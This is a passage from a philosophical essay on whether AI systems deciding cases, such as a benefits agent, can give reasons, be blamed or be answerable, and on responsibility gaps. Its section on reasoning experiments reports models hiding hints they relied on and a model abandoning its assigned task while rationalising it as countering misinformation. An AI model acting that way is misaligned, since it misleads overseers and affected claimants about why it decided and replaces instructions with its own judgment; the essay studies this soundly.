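In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi of Yale Law School argues that no improvement in the technology would allow a machine to give the right kind of reason. The paper imagines two judges that predict perfectly what a human judge would have written. One, a Martian, predicts from the positions of all the particles in its universe, and the other, a "syntax monster", from patterns in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and prints an impeccable opinion. If Tom asks for the real basis of the ruling, the Martian can only tell him about particles and the monster about patterns of characters. Neither answer gives Tom the justification he wants for being made to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

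The argument sets a low standard for human judges. A judge who says "there is a rule" meets it, even if the rule is pointless, and so does a tyrant who acts on a whim, because both offer something that purports to justify the demand. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not object to prediction where nobody needs a justification, so the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets. But he thinks all AI built on data works by correlation. A system that "judges" a post to be hate speech is predicting whether human moderators would flag it. He allows that such a machine might understand its rulings and even be conscious, but says they would still be based on correlation.

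He also doubts that a right of appeal would help. Everyone who lost would have grounds to appeal, and a human judge would then have to decide each case from scratch, which would make the machine's ruling redundant. Overworked judges might simply approve the machine's ruling. He is less confident about juries, which give no reasons. He suggests that each juror has a reason even if she keeps it secret, but admits that this may not be a full answer.

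Much depends on whether a machine that finds correlations can also be correctly described as reasoning. One objection is that a human judge's decision is also, at some level, just neurons firing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and that legal reasoning arises from neurons at a higher level. A defender of machines can argue in the same way that a language model that writes out the rule, checks each condition against the woman's file and then classifies her might also be reasoning at a higher level than its statistics. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes roughly this view, because imitating step-by-step human thought can produce new information.

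Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the outcome. If they do, the rule stated in them seems to be part of the basis of the decision, even if the steps are, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say, only more predicted text.

### Experiments on stated reasoning

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate in guiding the decision. A medical system's reasoning would be unfaithful if it made a plausible case for a diagnosis but left out a spurious correlation the system had relied on.

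In the usual test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The AI company Anthropic published a study of this kind in 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good outputs) acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time in that study.

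*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models' reasoning separately from the answers users see. In tests of 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, misleading hints influenced 10,506 answers. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4 per cent of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining 32 per cent or so. Someone who read the reasoning would have learned of the hint in nearly nine out of ten cases, compared with about one in three for someone who read only the answer.

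These models disclosed far more in their reasoning than the earlier result suggested, but the studies tested different models, so the figures do not establish a trend. Disclosure also varied greatly by model and kind of hint. The gap between reasoning and answer may matter most to the woman, because an office could easily send her the answer without the reasoning.

Models also give unfaithful reasons without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper's own method is to change the input and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. It also found reasoning that stated no false cause but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

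An office could run this kind of test on the woman's case. It could give the agent her file with the third report added, or with her age changed, and compare the outcomes, repeating each version many times in case the agent's output varies. Nobody can erase a human official's memory of a file before giving it to them again, so in this respect a machine's reasons are easier to check than a person's.

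A stated reason can also be real and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a source text they were supposed to follow faithfully. In one set of tests, 65.1 per cent of the reasoning traces from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rationalised the departure. On socially sensitive safety topics the figure was 96.7 per cent, and the model typically argued that the source was misinformation. A reader who had not seen the original instruction would see reasoning that looked responsible and would not know that the model had replaced its task. OpenAI's GPT-4o most often went wrong by departing from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3 per cent of the traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were faithful. These last two models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. A benefits agent could similarly reason sensibly about whether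 the woman is exaggerating when its task was to apply a rule about medical evidence.

A model's written reasoning seems to influence its answer more when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, and evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and links the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task. If this holds for benefit decisions, the woman has more reason to trust the agent's account in a complicated case than in an easy one.

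*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the suggestion that a limited computing budget can leave a model's reasoning incomplete, so a missing clue may not be a sign of concealment. It also warns that tests of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks. We therefore can't infer from these percentages how often a benefits agent would misstate its reasons, but an office that passed those reasons on untested would be taking a real risk.

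### Officials who do not know their own reasons

Human officials may be no better at reporting their reasons. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, discuss psychological evidence that people often don't know why they acted and may invent reasons when asked. In experiments they cite, pictures of a national flag led people to vote for more centrist parties, and disgusting faces changed their moral ratings. Vallor and Vierkant note that researchers dispute whether such findings can be reproduced and how much they matter outside the laboratory. Researchers also dispute the well-known claim that judges are harsher when they haven't eaten. This evidence isn't comparable with the tests on models, so it can't show whether officials or machines misreport their reasons more often.

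Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that if human judges have no real reasons either, this discredits human courts without justifying machine ones. That is a fair point about ideals, but an office still has to choose between an official and a machine, and if neither reliably reports its reasons, misreporting is no reason to prefer the official.

An example from Vallor and Vierkant suggests how people and machines might still differ. A clinician misses a diagnosis, and her patient is left permanently disabled. Looking back, she cannot accurately explain why she read the symptoms as she did, but she clearly must answer for the mistake. She can admit it, apologise, bear some of the consequences and change how she works. If a person can be answerable without knowing her reasons, then even a machine that reports its reasons perfectly might not be answerable.

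### What blame requires

In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that machines cannot be accountable because they cannot feel. She imagines creatures that behave exactly as moral agents do, giving to charity or betraying people, but have no experiences. She thinks they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them. To act for a moral reason one must value something, and in her view a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms would be an instruction to it, not a reason. Locking the robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values it.

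Véliz also imagines someone asking a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it responds to this reason when it moves. But Darwall used a trodden foot to distinguish sympathising with someone's pain from recognising her authority to make a demand, and Véliz's example concerns only sympathy. A man who could not imagine your pain might still recognise that you are entitled to demand that he move. So a machine may not need to feel in order to understand a demand. It is hard, however, to see how anyone could have guilt without feeling, and Darwall regards guilt as part of holding oneself responsible. Véliz's argument is therefore stronger against blaming machines than against questioning them.

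Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the objectives people set for them. People now change a language model's output by arguing with it, and the models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* set aside an assigned task and generated arguments that the source was misinformation. Véliz could reply that training produced these responses, but upbringing produces many human responses too, so her case has to rest on the claim about feeling.

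Vallor and Vierkant, philosophers at Edinburgh, see being responsible as a skill that needs constant practice rather than a fixed trait. Blame helps people keep up the skill because they are vulnerable to others' anger and disappointment. A clinician who is blamed may feel shame, lose confidence or lose her professional standing. A machine has nothing comparable at stake, so a patient's anger cannot affect it in this way.

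Engineers can improve a machine after a complaint. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that being able to behave reliably according to moral norms is enough for responsible agency. Vallor and Vierkant disagree, because a machine's improvement depends on designers, users and regulators who understand the moral reasons for it. They borrow a comparison with an asteroid, which does not become responsible just because someone can steer it away from Earth. They also worry that the people around a machine may be too numerous and too remote to be vulnerable to those it harms.

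Tollon reaches a similar result by taking Shoemaker's senses of responsibility one at a time. Existing systems care about nothing, so their conduct reveals no character. They make no judgments, so nobody can ask about the quality of their judgment. They cannot weigh other people's interests or take up other people's perspectives, so they cannot show anyone poor regard. He concludes that people should take the objective attitude towards these systems, as they do towards others who are exempt from blame.

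His claim about judgment is the least secure. He supports it by saying that AI can only give technical explanations of its behaviour, but current models also offer justifications. The experiments on faithfulness examine whether these justifications are connected to how the models reach their answers. They provide no evidence that the models care about anyone.

### Partial inclusion

The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose work is discussed by Tollon and by Vallor and Vierkant, thinks people can include machines in some practices of responsibility without treating them as moral agents. He proposes "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. In Tollon's example, a viewer asks Netflix why it suggested a series and learns that the cause was her viewing history or a sponsorship deal. Tollon sees some use in this, but warns that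 companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in a system's design.

Tigard also points out that people hold one another responsible in many ways, often to improve future conduct and not because anyone deserves to suffer. People already have ways of dealing with dogs that bite, and they could also demand that machines do better. Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this, but object that an exchange of information leaves out moral emotion and mutual vulnerability. If the woman only wants to know what happened to her claim, information may be most of what she needs. Demanding that the agent do better is harder to distinguish from managing it, which is already part of taking the objective attitude toward it.

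Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that people stop asking what a machine really is. They treat personhood as a divisible bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer because doing so is useful. A community could make a machine liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, and treat it as culpable without deciding whether it is conscious.

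Maritime law allows people to sue a ship itself, because its owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, and a court can have the ship seized and sold to pay them. Leibo and colleagues use this as a precedent for AI agents. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its capital or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, perhaps in a public register, so that claimants could identify it.

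The woman does not have the problem this proposal is meant to solve, because her agent belongs to an office that she can find and that has a budget. If the law sent her to the agent instead, the office might avoid a claim it ought to meet, and Véliz warns that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. The proposal makes more sense for an ownerless agent, but seizing its capital gives the victim money without acknowledgement. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, the reactive attitudes are important to how victims make sense of harm for which nobody is responsible. Leibo and colleagues would say the right question is whether a practice is useful, but a practice can be useful for compensating people and do very little for someone who wants an apology.

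### Apology and forgiveness

For Strawson, a person who asks for forgiveness repudiates an attitude that the other person might properly resent. The agent can do part of this by stating that it never retrieved the third report and should have. That statement is worth something to the woman, particularly if it is treated as an admission that the office must act on.

Repudiation also concerns future conduct. Unless the agent remembers the exchange or the office alters the system, the next claimant with a missing report may meet the same fault. The office may also have changed models since the decision, so that the system apologising is not the one that made it. And if the agent would apologise in the same words to anyone who sounded upset, including a claimant whose file it had handled perfectly, the apology is not evidence that something went wrong. An office could prevent this by allowing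 the agent to apologise only after a finding of error.

Vallor and Vierkant observe that someone who has suffered harm may care less about an explanation than about a sincere apology, a remedy or a reform. The agent can restore the payments and report that the office has changed its procedure, but it is more doubtful that it can apologize sincerely. If the agent has no feelings, its apology is like the recorded apology for a late train, which passengers take as coming from the railway. It isn't insincere in the way a liar's apology is, because it hides no contrary feeling. The woman could take the agent's apology as the office's and ask whether anyone there means it.

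A person affected by a machine's decision may stop being angry with the machine and be better off for it. But if the machine never had an attitude towards her, this is closer to getting over anger at a storm than to forgiving someone.

### Commitments and something to lose

Many of these objections apply to machines as they are now. Tollon limits his conclusions to existing systems and leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. Vallor and Vierkant deny that today's systems can be moral agents, though they describe the hardware and software as intrinsically invulnerable. Véliz's argument covers any machine that cannot feel, however intelligent. She cites psychopaths as evidence that a being can be intelligent without having moral emotions. But she accepts that machines might one day be similar enough to people to warrant caution, and thinks they would probably need bodies like ours.

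Tasioulas extends his denial to the artificial general intelligence that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, because Russell understands intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, which need not include the ability to assess them. In a footnote, however, Tasioulas asks why a genuinely superintelligent system would fail to recognise objective values. Ebrahimi Afrouzi claims the firmest limit on future AI, but his argument covers only systems that work by correlation. He calls a machine that decided for normative reasons purely fictional.

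Tasioulas thinks that a machine cannot be answerable because it cannot make commitments. A hypothetical agent could come close to making them. It would have a registered identity and remember its cases, and what it told one claimant about a rule would bind it in later cases. It would lose part of its deposit, or its licence to decide claims, if a tribunal found that it had ignored evidence or misreported its reasons.

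Questioning this agent would be much more worthwhile. The woman could hold it to its earlier statements, and she would have some ground for believing its reasons, since it could lose something by giving false ones. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when people can treat their outputs as reasons for belief. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means, roughly, taking responsibility for defending it. An agent that had to defend its statements or lose something would partly meet this concern.

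Blame would change less. If the agent reported its reasons accurately only to protect its deposit, the officials who set the penalty would still be managing it by threat. To be a fitting target of blame, the agent would also have to treat the woman's demand as binding when no penalty was likely. Investigators could look for evidence of this by comparing its conduct in cases it had reason to think a tribunal would review with its conduct in other cases. Véliz would not consider even good results enough unless the agent could feel the loss. Vallor and Vierkant would also want it to understand moral norms and the reasons behind people's reactions.

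The woman could forgive the agent as a creditor forgives a debt, by waiving the penalty. She could forgive it in Strawson's sense only if it had disregarded her and now disowned that attitude. An agent capable of this might have claims of its own, since Véliz thinks that if machines were moral agents, people would presumably have to consider them bearers of rights. If it could also suffer from being blamed, an office would need a very good reason to build it. Giving claimants someone to blame does not seem good enough when human officials could take on that role.

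## Whether a person can take on answerability for a machine's decision

If a machine cannot answer for its decisions, a human could answer for them instead, but the humans involved may have done nothing wrong. Andreas Matthias observed in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that this does not work for machines that learn, because nobody can predict how they will behave. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally count as a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, rejected all three, and opposed the use of such weapons.

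In the earlier case, the agent misread a badly formatted date and stopped the woman's benefit. Suppose the engineers had tested the agent on thousands of files, the managers had followed the guidance on buying such systems, and no official had seen her file. All of them could truthfully say that they neither controlled nor foresaw the error.

Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, that people may lack someone to blame or someone who owes them an explanation, and that filling one gap may leave the other open.

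### Accepting blame in advance

The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough military or political rank could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility before the fighting starts for whatever military robots do, even if only this agreement connects her to a particular killing. They would make the agreement a condition of holding the post, and it would expose her to blame and punishment. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a head of department who agrees on appointment to take the blame for every decision the AI agent makes.

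They compare this with consenting to an operation, where a patient accepts the normal risks, and with taking a job, where someone acquires duties she did not have before. Both comparisons fall short. The patient gives up a complaint about harm to himself, but the commander would be accepting complaints from other people. The new employee takes on duties to act, but not guilt for what others do.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objected in 2022 that agreeing beforehand to take the blame cannot make the commander blameworthy. If she took every reasonable precaution, blame does not fit her, even if she agreed to it. If she sent the weapon out without adequate checks, she is to blame whether or not she agreed. Kiener thinks that blaming the careful commander would be a mistake on all the main theories of blame. If blame is a judgment that someone acted badly, the judgment would be false. If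 it is a kind of anger, the anger would be misplaced. If it means changing one's relationship with someone, for instance by no longer counting them as a friend, there would be no reason for the change.

In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) considers the reply that there might be an attitude much like blame that does not presuppose fault. He finds this reply ad hoc without an independent reason to think such an attitude exists.

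Champagne and Tonkens could keep the penalties without the blame, as the law does with strict liability. Kiener replies that this is unfair to a commander who cannot foresee what she is agreeing to and has no further say once she takes the post. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer, but she could then refuse, and the responsibility gap would remain.

Kiener seems right that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to be. But the agreement can affect whether someone is to blame later. A head of department who accepts responsibility for the agent takes on duties to monitor it and act on warnings. If she then ignores a run of complaints about misread dates, she is at fault, and she might not have been if she had never been responsible for the agent.

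### Making oneself answerable

Kiener kept the idea that people can take on responsibility by saying so, but he replaced blame with answerability. An answerable person has to explain themselves, and may also have to apologise, find out how the injured people are doing and prevent a repetition. If the head of department told the woman "I take responsibility for this", the head would owe her these things. The head could say it after the harm as well as before.

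Philosophers call this sort of ability a normative power. People who have one can change what they owe each other, or what they may do to each other, just by communicating that they intend to. If a friend promises to help you move house, he takes on a new obligation, and you can insist on it or release him from it.

Kiener's main argument draws on the philosopher David Owens, who holds that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. People who make promises have a matching interest in being able to give others that control. Kiener argues that there is also an "answerability interest". The woman wants an explanation, but she also wants somebody to *owe* it to her, so that she can demand or waive it. If nobody owes her one, her loss looks like a natural misfortune, or like damage to an object that an insurer handles. Normally, someone who helped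 to cause a harm is answerable for it anyway. When nobody is, only a volunteer can satisfy the injured person's answerability interest. The volunteer may also gain, because she can comfort the injured person and act generously.

Kiener argues that someone still needs to volunteer, because the woman's interest, strong as it is, does not create the obligation on its own. Your neighbour may very much want you to be obliged to paint his house, but that does not oblige you to do it. Kiener grants that people's needs can create duties to help them, but such duties often fall on no one in particular. A declaration would give the woman a specific person to turn to.

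Kiener has a second argument for readers who reject Owens's account. It draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that correct moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Gary Watson argued that a principle letting people bind themselves by promising meets this test. Kiener thinks a principle letting them take on answerability does too, because the injured person gets something important, and the volunteer chooses her burden and does not expose herself to undeserved blame.

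This may be too quick, because someone could reasonably reject the principle if it let powerful people pressure others into taking responsibility. Da Silva imagines several teams who build separate parts of a medical tool. The tool's licence requires a named person to be responsible for its errors. The team chosen by lottery to supply the name votes for its least popular member, who did little more than assist. Kiener limits the power to people who were involved in developing or using the system, but that limit would not exclude this man. The principle would also have to require that volunteers act freely. Kiener could take that condition from promising, since promises made under duress do not normally bind.

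It is also unclear what the declaration adds to an ordinary promise. The head of department could promise to explain the decision, pay the arrears and have the fault fixed, and she would then owe the woman all of this. But a promise cannot make an apology fitting. According to Kiener, a person can apologise only for something she is responsible for, and otherwise she merely expresses regret. So the power Kiener describes goes beyond promising only if saying "I take responsibility" can change the speaker's responsibility for something that has already happened. The analogy with promising does not show that it can, because promises concern what people will do. Kiener later wrote in *AI and Responsibility* that the strongest objection to his view is that responsibility cannot appear out of the blue.

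Da Silva similarly doubts whether a new chief executive can really apologise for conduct he had no part in. Kiener might agree, since he thinks an outsider who claims responsibility may insult the victims or draw attention away from the people who ought to come forward. David Enoch, who defends a similar power, also denies that people can take responsibility for things wholly unconnected with their agency, such as the motion of the planets.

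Kiener judges how valuable it would be for someone involved to step forward by how close that person was to the outcome and how much their contribution mattered. The engineer who wrote the part of the agent that reads dates contributed a great deal but is remote from the woman. The call-centre worker who read her the outcome is close to her but contributed almost nothing. The head of department does fairly well on both if she chose the agent and could have withdrawn it. An ombudsman could investigate and explain the error but could not take on answerability for it.

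Even people who have this power may not use it, because answering is a burden. Kiener's reasons for using it include generosity, the value of good relationships, and the value of acknowledging that one's actions affect others in ways one cannot control. He thinks using it can be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else could give a meaningful answer, because walking away would humiliate the victim. Officials in a large office may give these reasons little weight, since each can hope that a colleague will step forward, and an admission may count against whoever makes it.

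Kiener accepts that there is no guarantee anyone will volunteer, and suggests making answerability a condition of certain posts. This resembles the blank check but is easier to defend, because whoever holds the post agrees only to give an answer, and a good answer may clear them of blame. They would not be volunteering in the ordinary sense, but the woman would know whom to ask.

### The lorry driver

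In later work, Kiener argues that many people are answerable for the harm a machine causes whether or not they volunteer. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used it to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of having been the one who did it, while Kiener asks what the driver owes the child's parents. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) treats the case as a paradox in which three plausible claims cannot all be true. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) develops his solution at book length and applies it to AI.

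The solution is that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver is answerable for the child's death even though he did everything the duty required. Kiener calls this strict answerability because it does not depend on fault. Unlike someone who faces strict liability in law, the driver can still escape blame and penalties by showing that he took care. The parents may demand an account from him, which can be simply that he did his best and it was not enough. They may want to hear this from him even if they already know exactly what happened.

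Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. The disagreement matters when a machine decides, because the head of department never formed a judgment about whether the woman could work. If answerability requires such a judgment, the head of department is not answerable for the refusal, though she may be answerable for choosing the agent. On Kiener's view, she can be answerable for the harm itself.

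Kiener's argument relies on a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner. Gardner held that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, even if the failure was justified, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Suppose a parent has a reason to take her children to the beach today, but something more urgent prevents her. She should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver cannot undo the death. But he would insult the victim's parents if he called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, so the next best thing must include answering them. Kiener does not claim that this argument is conclusive, but he offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

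The parent at the beach failed to do what she had reason to do, but the driver took all the care he should have, so it is not obvious that he has an unmet reason. Kiener replies that the driver took his precautions in order to avoid a collision, and they failed. This reply works if the driver had a reason not to hit the child as well as a reason to be careful. He plausibly did, since people have reason to drive carefully largely because they have reason not to hurt anyone.

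A shrug from the driver would be callous, but it is less clear how much follows from that. A passenger who shrugged would be callous too, and he did not cause the death. Perhaps the driver would only breach a duty of decency that everyone at the scene owes the parents. In Kiener's favour, the parents could reasonably ask the driver how fast he was going and when he saw the child, and expect him to account for his driving, whereas they could ask the passenger only as a witness.

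These questions are about the driver's own conduct. By the same reasoning, the head of department owes the woman an explanation of why the head chose the agent, how the office tested it and what the head did after learning of the error. The head does not have to present the agent's reasons as her own. Kiener adds that an answerable person need not be able to report in detail what happened, so people can be answerable for harm caused by a system that nobody fully understands. This makes it easier to find someone answerable, but the woman may learn a lot about the office's testing and very little about why the agent classified her as able to work.

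### Too many people to ask

When a machine causes harm, many people may meet Kiener's two conditions. In one of his examples, Carol, an engineer, has designed a self-driving car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

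Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and that neither one's contribution excuses the other. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that a person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Answerability does not come in degrees, though the size of a person's contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is and whom the victim should approach first.

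Only causes that actually contributed to the harm count. Suppose the benefits office has a second program that would have made the same mistake if the agent had not already stopped the payments. On Kiener's view, the designer of the second program is not answerable for the woman's loss, although other claimants have reason to worry about that program.

Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general duty to guard against the risks that normally go with it. They also have duties that depend on their roles. Engineers should build in safeguards, testers should try unusual cases, and executives should not let commercial goals override safety. He concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, where others see a gap. This creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

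Describing the general duty more broadly makes more people answerable, but many of them will have little to say to the claimant. The benefits agent, for example, may run on a general-purpose language model whose developers never thought about disability claims. Those developers plausibly had a duty to guard against the model misreading documents, but it is harder to say that they had a duty to guard against a claimant losing her income.

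Taking on answerability has a new purpose on this view. It gives others permission to hold a person answerable, so they do not treat her unjustly by choosing her. It does not create her responsibility, because she was already answerable. The 2025 book draws on states' ability to waive their immunity in international law, which looks like a good parallel. A state that waives its immunity allows a claim against it to proceed but does not create the claim.

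The injustice of singling people out may be less serious than Kiener suggests. Having to explain something is a light burden compared with punishment, and institutions routinely give it to particular people, such as complaints officers. The woman's difficulty is more practical. Even if the engineer, the tester and the manager are all answerable for her whole loss, perhaps none of them knows the whole story. The engineer can tell her how the agent reads dates, the tester which cases he tried, and the manager why the office bought the system, but each might send her to someone else for the rest. An office that wants to answer her therefore needs to give one person the job of collecting these accounts, and enough access to do it.

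### When the refusal was correct

Kiener's conditions fit the case of the misread date well. The woman lost money she was entitled to, several people contributed to this through their work, and they had a duty to guard against wrongful refusals. They owe her an answer even if they were all careful.

Suppose instead that the agent was right, and that she counts as able to work under the rules. The decision still leaves her poorer, so in one sense it harms her. But nobody at the office had a duty to guard against this, because the office is supposed to stop paying people who do not qualify. Kiener's second condition therefore fails. He can still accept that the office owes her an answer, because he offers his conditions as sufficient for answerability, not necessary. But most decisions in a well-run office are correct, so an account based on harm does not cover most of the people who might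 ask for reasons.

When the letter arrives, the woman does not know whether the refusal was correct. If the office owed answers only to people it had wrongly refused, she would have to prove the mistake before learning the reasons, which she may need in order to find it.

Kiener could widen the idea of harm to include deciding about someone without properly considering her evidence. Grant and colleagues' duties of consideration would support this. This wider idea would cover a case in which the agent misread the date and the woman turned out to be able to work anyway, but not a refusal that was both correct and careful.

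For such a refusal, it seems better to say that the office must answer because it holds public power over her income, which is closer to Lazar's view. Or the office could promise every claimant an explanation. An ordinary promise is enough, because a correct and careful decision calls for reasons but not an apology.

### Scepticism about the gap

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. Peter Königs, whose view Da Silva summarises, calls such gaps a "philosophical mirage". He would recognise one only if nobody is responsible for the harm, the machine's autonomy is the reason, and the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. He thinks most supposed examples fail the last condition. This is probably true of many mistakes about benefits. If badly formatted dates are common in medical files, an office that never tested its agent on them has been careless.

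Da Silva replies that a small change to an example can bring the gap back. For instance, several people might build a diagnostic system in a garage, each falling only slightly short of what they should do, with no company to take responsibility for the rest. He also notes that there may be gaps in answerability even if gaps in blame are an illusion.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but nobody can blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone. The two halves of the definition therefore contradict each other.

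The argument depends on that definition. A person can claim, without contradiction, only that a machine has caused harm and that no human meets the usual tests of control and knowledge. A person can also claim without contradiction that the victim has an interest nobody can satisfy, since people often have such interests. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge other useful ways to understand responsibility gaps, which their argument does not address.

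Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody should be blamed. In other cases, the blame belongs to an earlier act or omission. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he could have avoided getting into it. At a factory, the workers who run a machine may have an excuse for an injury, while the safety officers who never installed a guard do not. People also tend to reason, as Sparrow did, that a human who had done the same thing would be to blame, so somebody must be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler breaks a window.

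They would rather talk about control gaps. A machine has a control gap if it responds to moral considerations, or imitates such responses, less well than it should, and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap. This approach usefully directs attention to the time before anyone gets hurt. The office would have to ask whether the agent was fit to decide claims at all before letting it stop anyone's payments.

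But the argument about incoherence concerns blame, and the woman can ask for an answer without blaming anyone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes is not to blame. Kiener can agree and add that the driver still owes an answer to the people she injured.

John Danaher accepts that there are gaps but thinks some are desirable. Da Silva reports that Danaher has in mind choices in which even the right decision will hurt someone. Handing such a choice to a machine can spare people the anguish of making it. This may be a good reason to let a machine choose which of two hospital patients gets a scarce treatment, but it does not seem a good reason to leave the other patient without an explanation, since giving one need not cause anyone the same anguish.

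### When someone should fill the gap

Da Silva wants to fill some gaps and leave others alone. By filling a gap, he means that someone who is not fully responsible does what a responsible person would have had to do, such as apologising or paying compensation. Since this puts a burden on someone who does not strictly deserve it, Da Silva sets six conditions:

1. The harm, or the threatened harm, is more than trivial.
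2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Doing so serves a purpose of holding people responsible, such as compensation or apology.
5. There is a particular person or body that others can fairly call on.
6. Nothing else would serve the same purpose.

If a pricing program occasionally overcharges someone a dollar for a film, finding a person to apologise is not worthwhile. The woman's lost income is serious enough to warrant an apology from a person. But if the agent makes fewer mistakes than officials would, that might justify a gap in answerability. The office can pay her the arrears, and someone there can explain what happened.

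The last condition applies differently to each thing she is asking for. On Da Silva's view, nobody should have to accept responsibility just so that she can be repaid, because a compensation fund could repay her without it. A fund cannot explain the decision or apologise for it, so those tasks may still require a person.

The fifth condition protects that person. Da Silva describes a successful cancer test that the government will allow on the market only if one member of the development team accepts responsibility for all the harm it causes. Many patients benefit from the test, and he thinks it unjust for one developer to bear the whole risk. An official who only has to answer questions risks much less than a developer who has to pay damages. But if the office makes 200 mistakes, one head of department cannot study every file and talk to every claimant properly alongside her other work.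 It would be fairer for the office to use part of the money it saves through the agent to pay staff who have the time to do this.

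## What a stand-in can and cannot give the affected person

If the office hires those staff and one of them is answerable to the woman whose benefit the agent stopped, she has someone to question. But the staff member can answer only for what people did, and perhaps no person decided her case.

People choose an automated system's training data and type of model, judge how well it performs, and decide to use it for a certain kind of case. Tasioulas calls their responsibility for these choices distal answerability. They often cannot anticipate what the system will decide. They also answer diffusely to everyone it affects as a group, while a judge answers directly and personally to the litigant. People are responsible, but not in the way the litigant has reason to value, so Tasioulas does not see the problem as mainly a responsibility gap.

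This contrast combines whom people answer to with what they answer for. If the head of department sits down with the woman, she answers the woman as directly and personally as a judge would, but still only about the agent in general.

How much that matters depends on what went wrong. If the agent misreads every badly formatted date, the woman's complaint is about the system, and the head of department can answer it better than an official who saw only one file. If the agent had two conflicting medical reports and relied on the one that counted against her, she will want to know why, and the office's test results will not help her much.

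### Endorsing a decision about one person

Susienka requires a human to endorse the judgment about the particular person. An official who reads the woman's file and signs the letter might have done this, but a manager who adopted the system without considering her has not.

Susienka doubts that an official's sign-off would be enough in practice. Officials feel pressure to go along with the output, and an office that bought a system to save time has little reason to reward people for slowing the work down. Her example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers did not intend courts to rely on it alone, but she says courts frequently have. She also thinks sign-off leaves a distance between the official and the person affected, which weakens the official's sense of responsibility.

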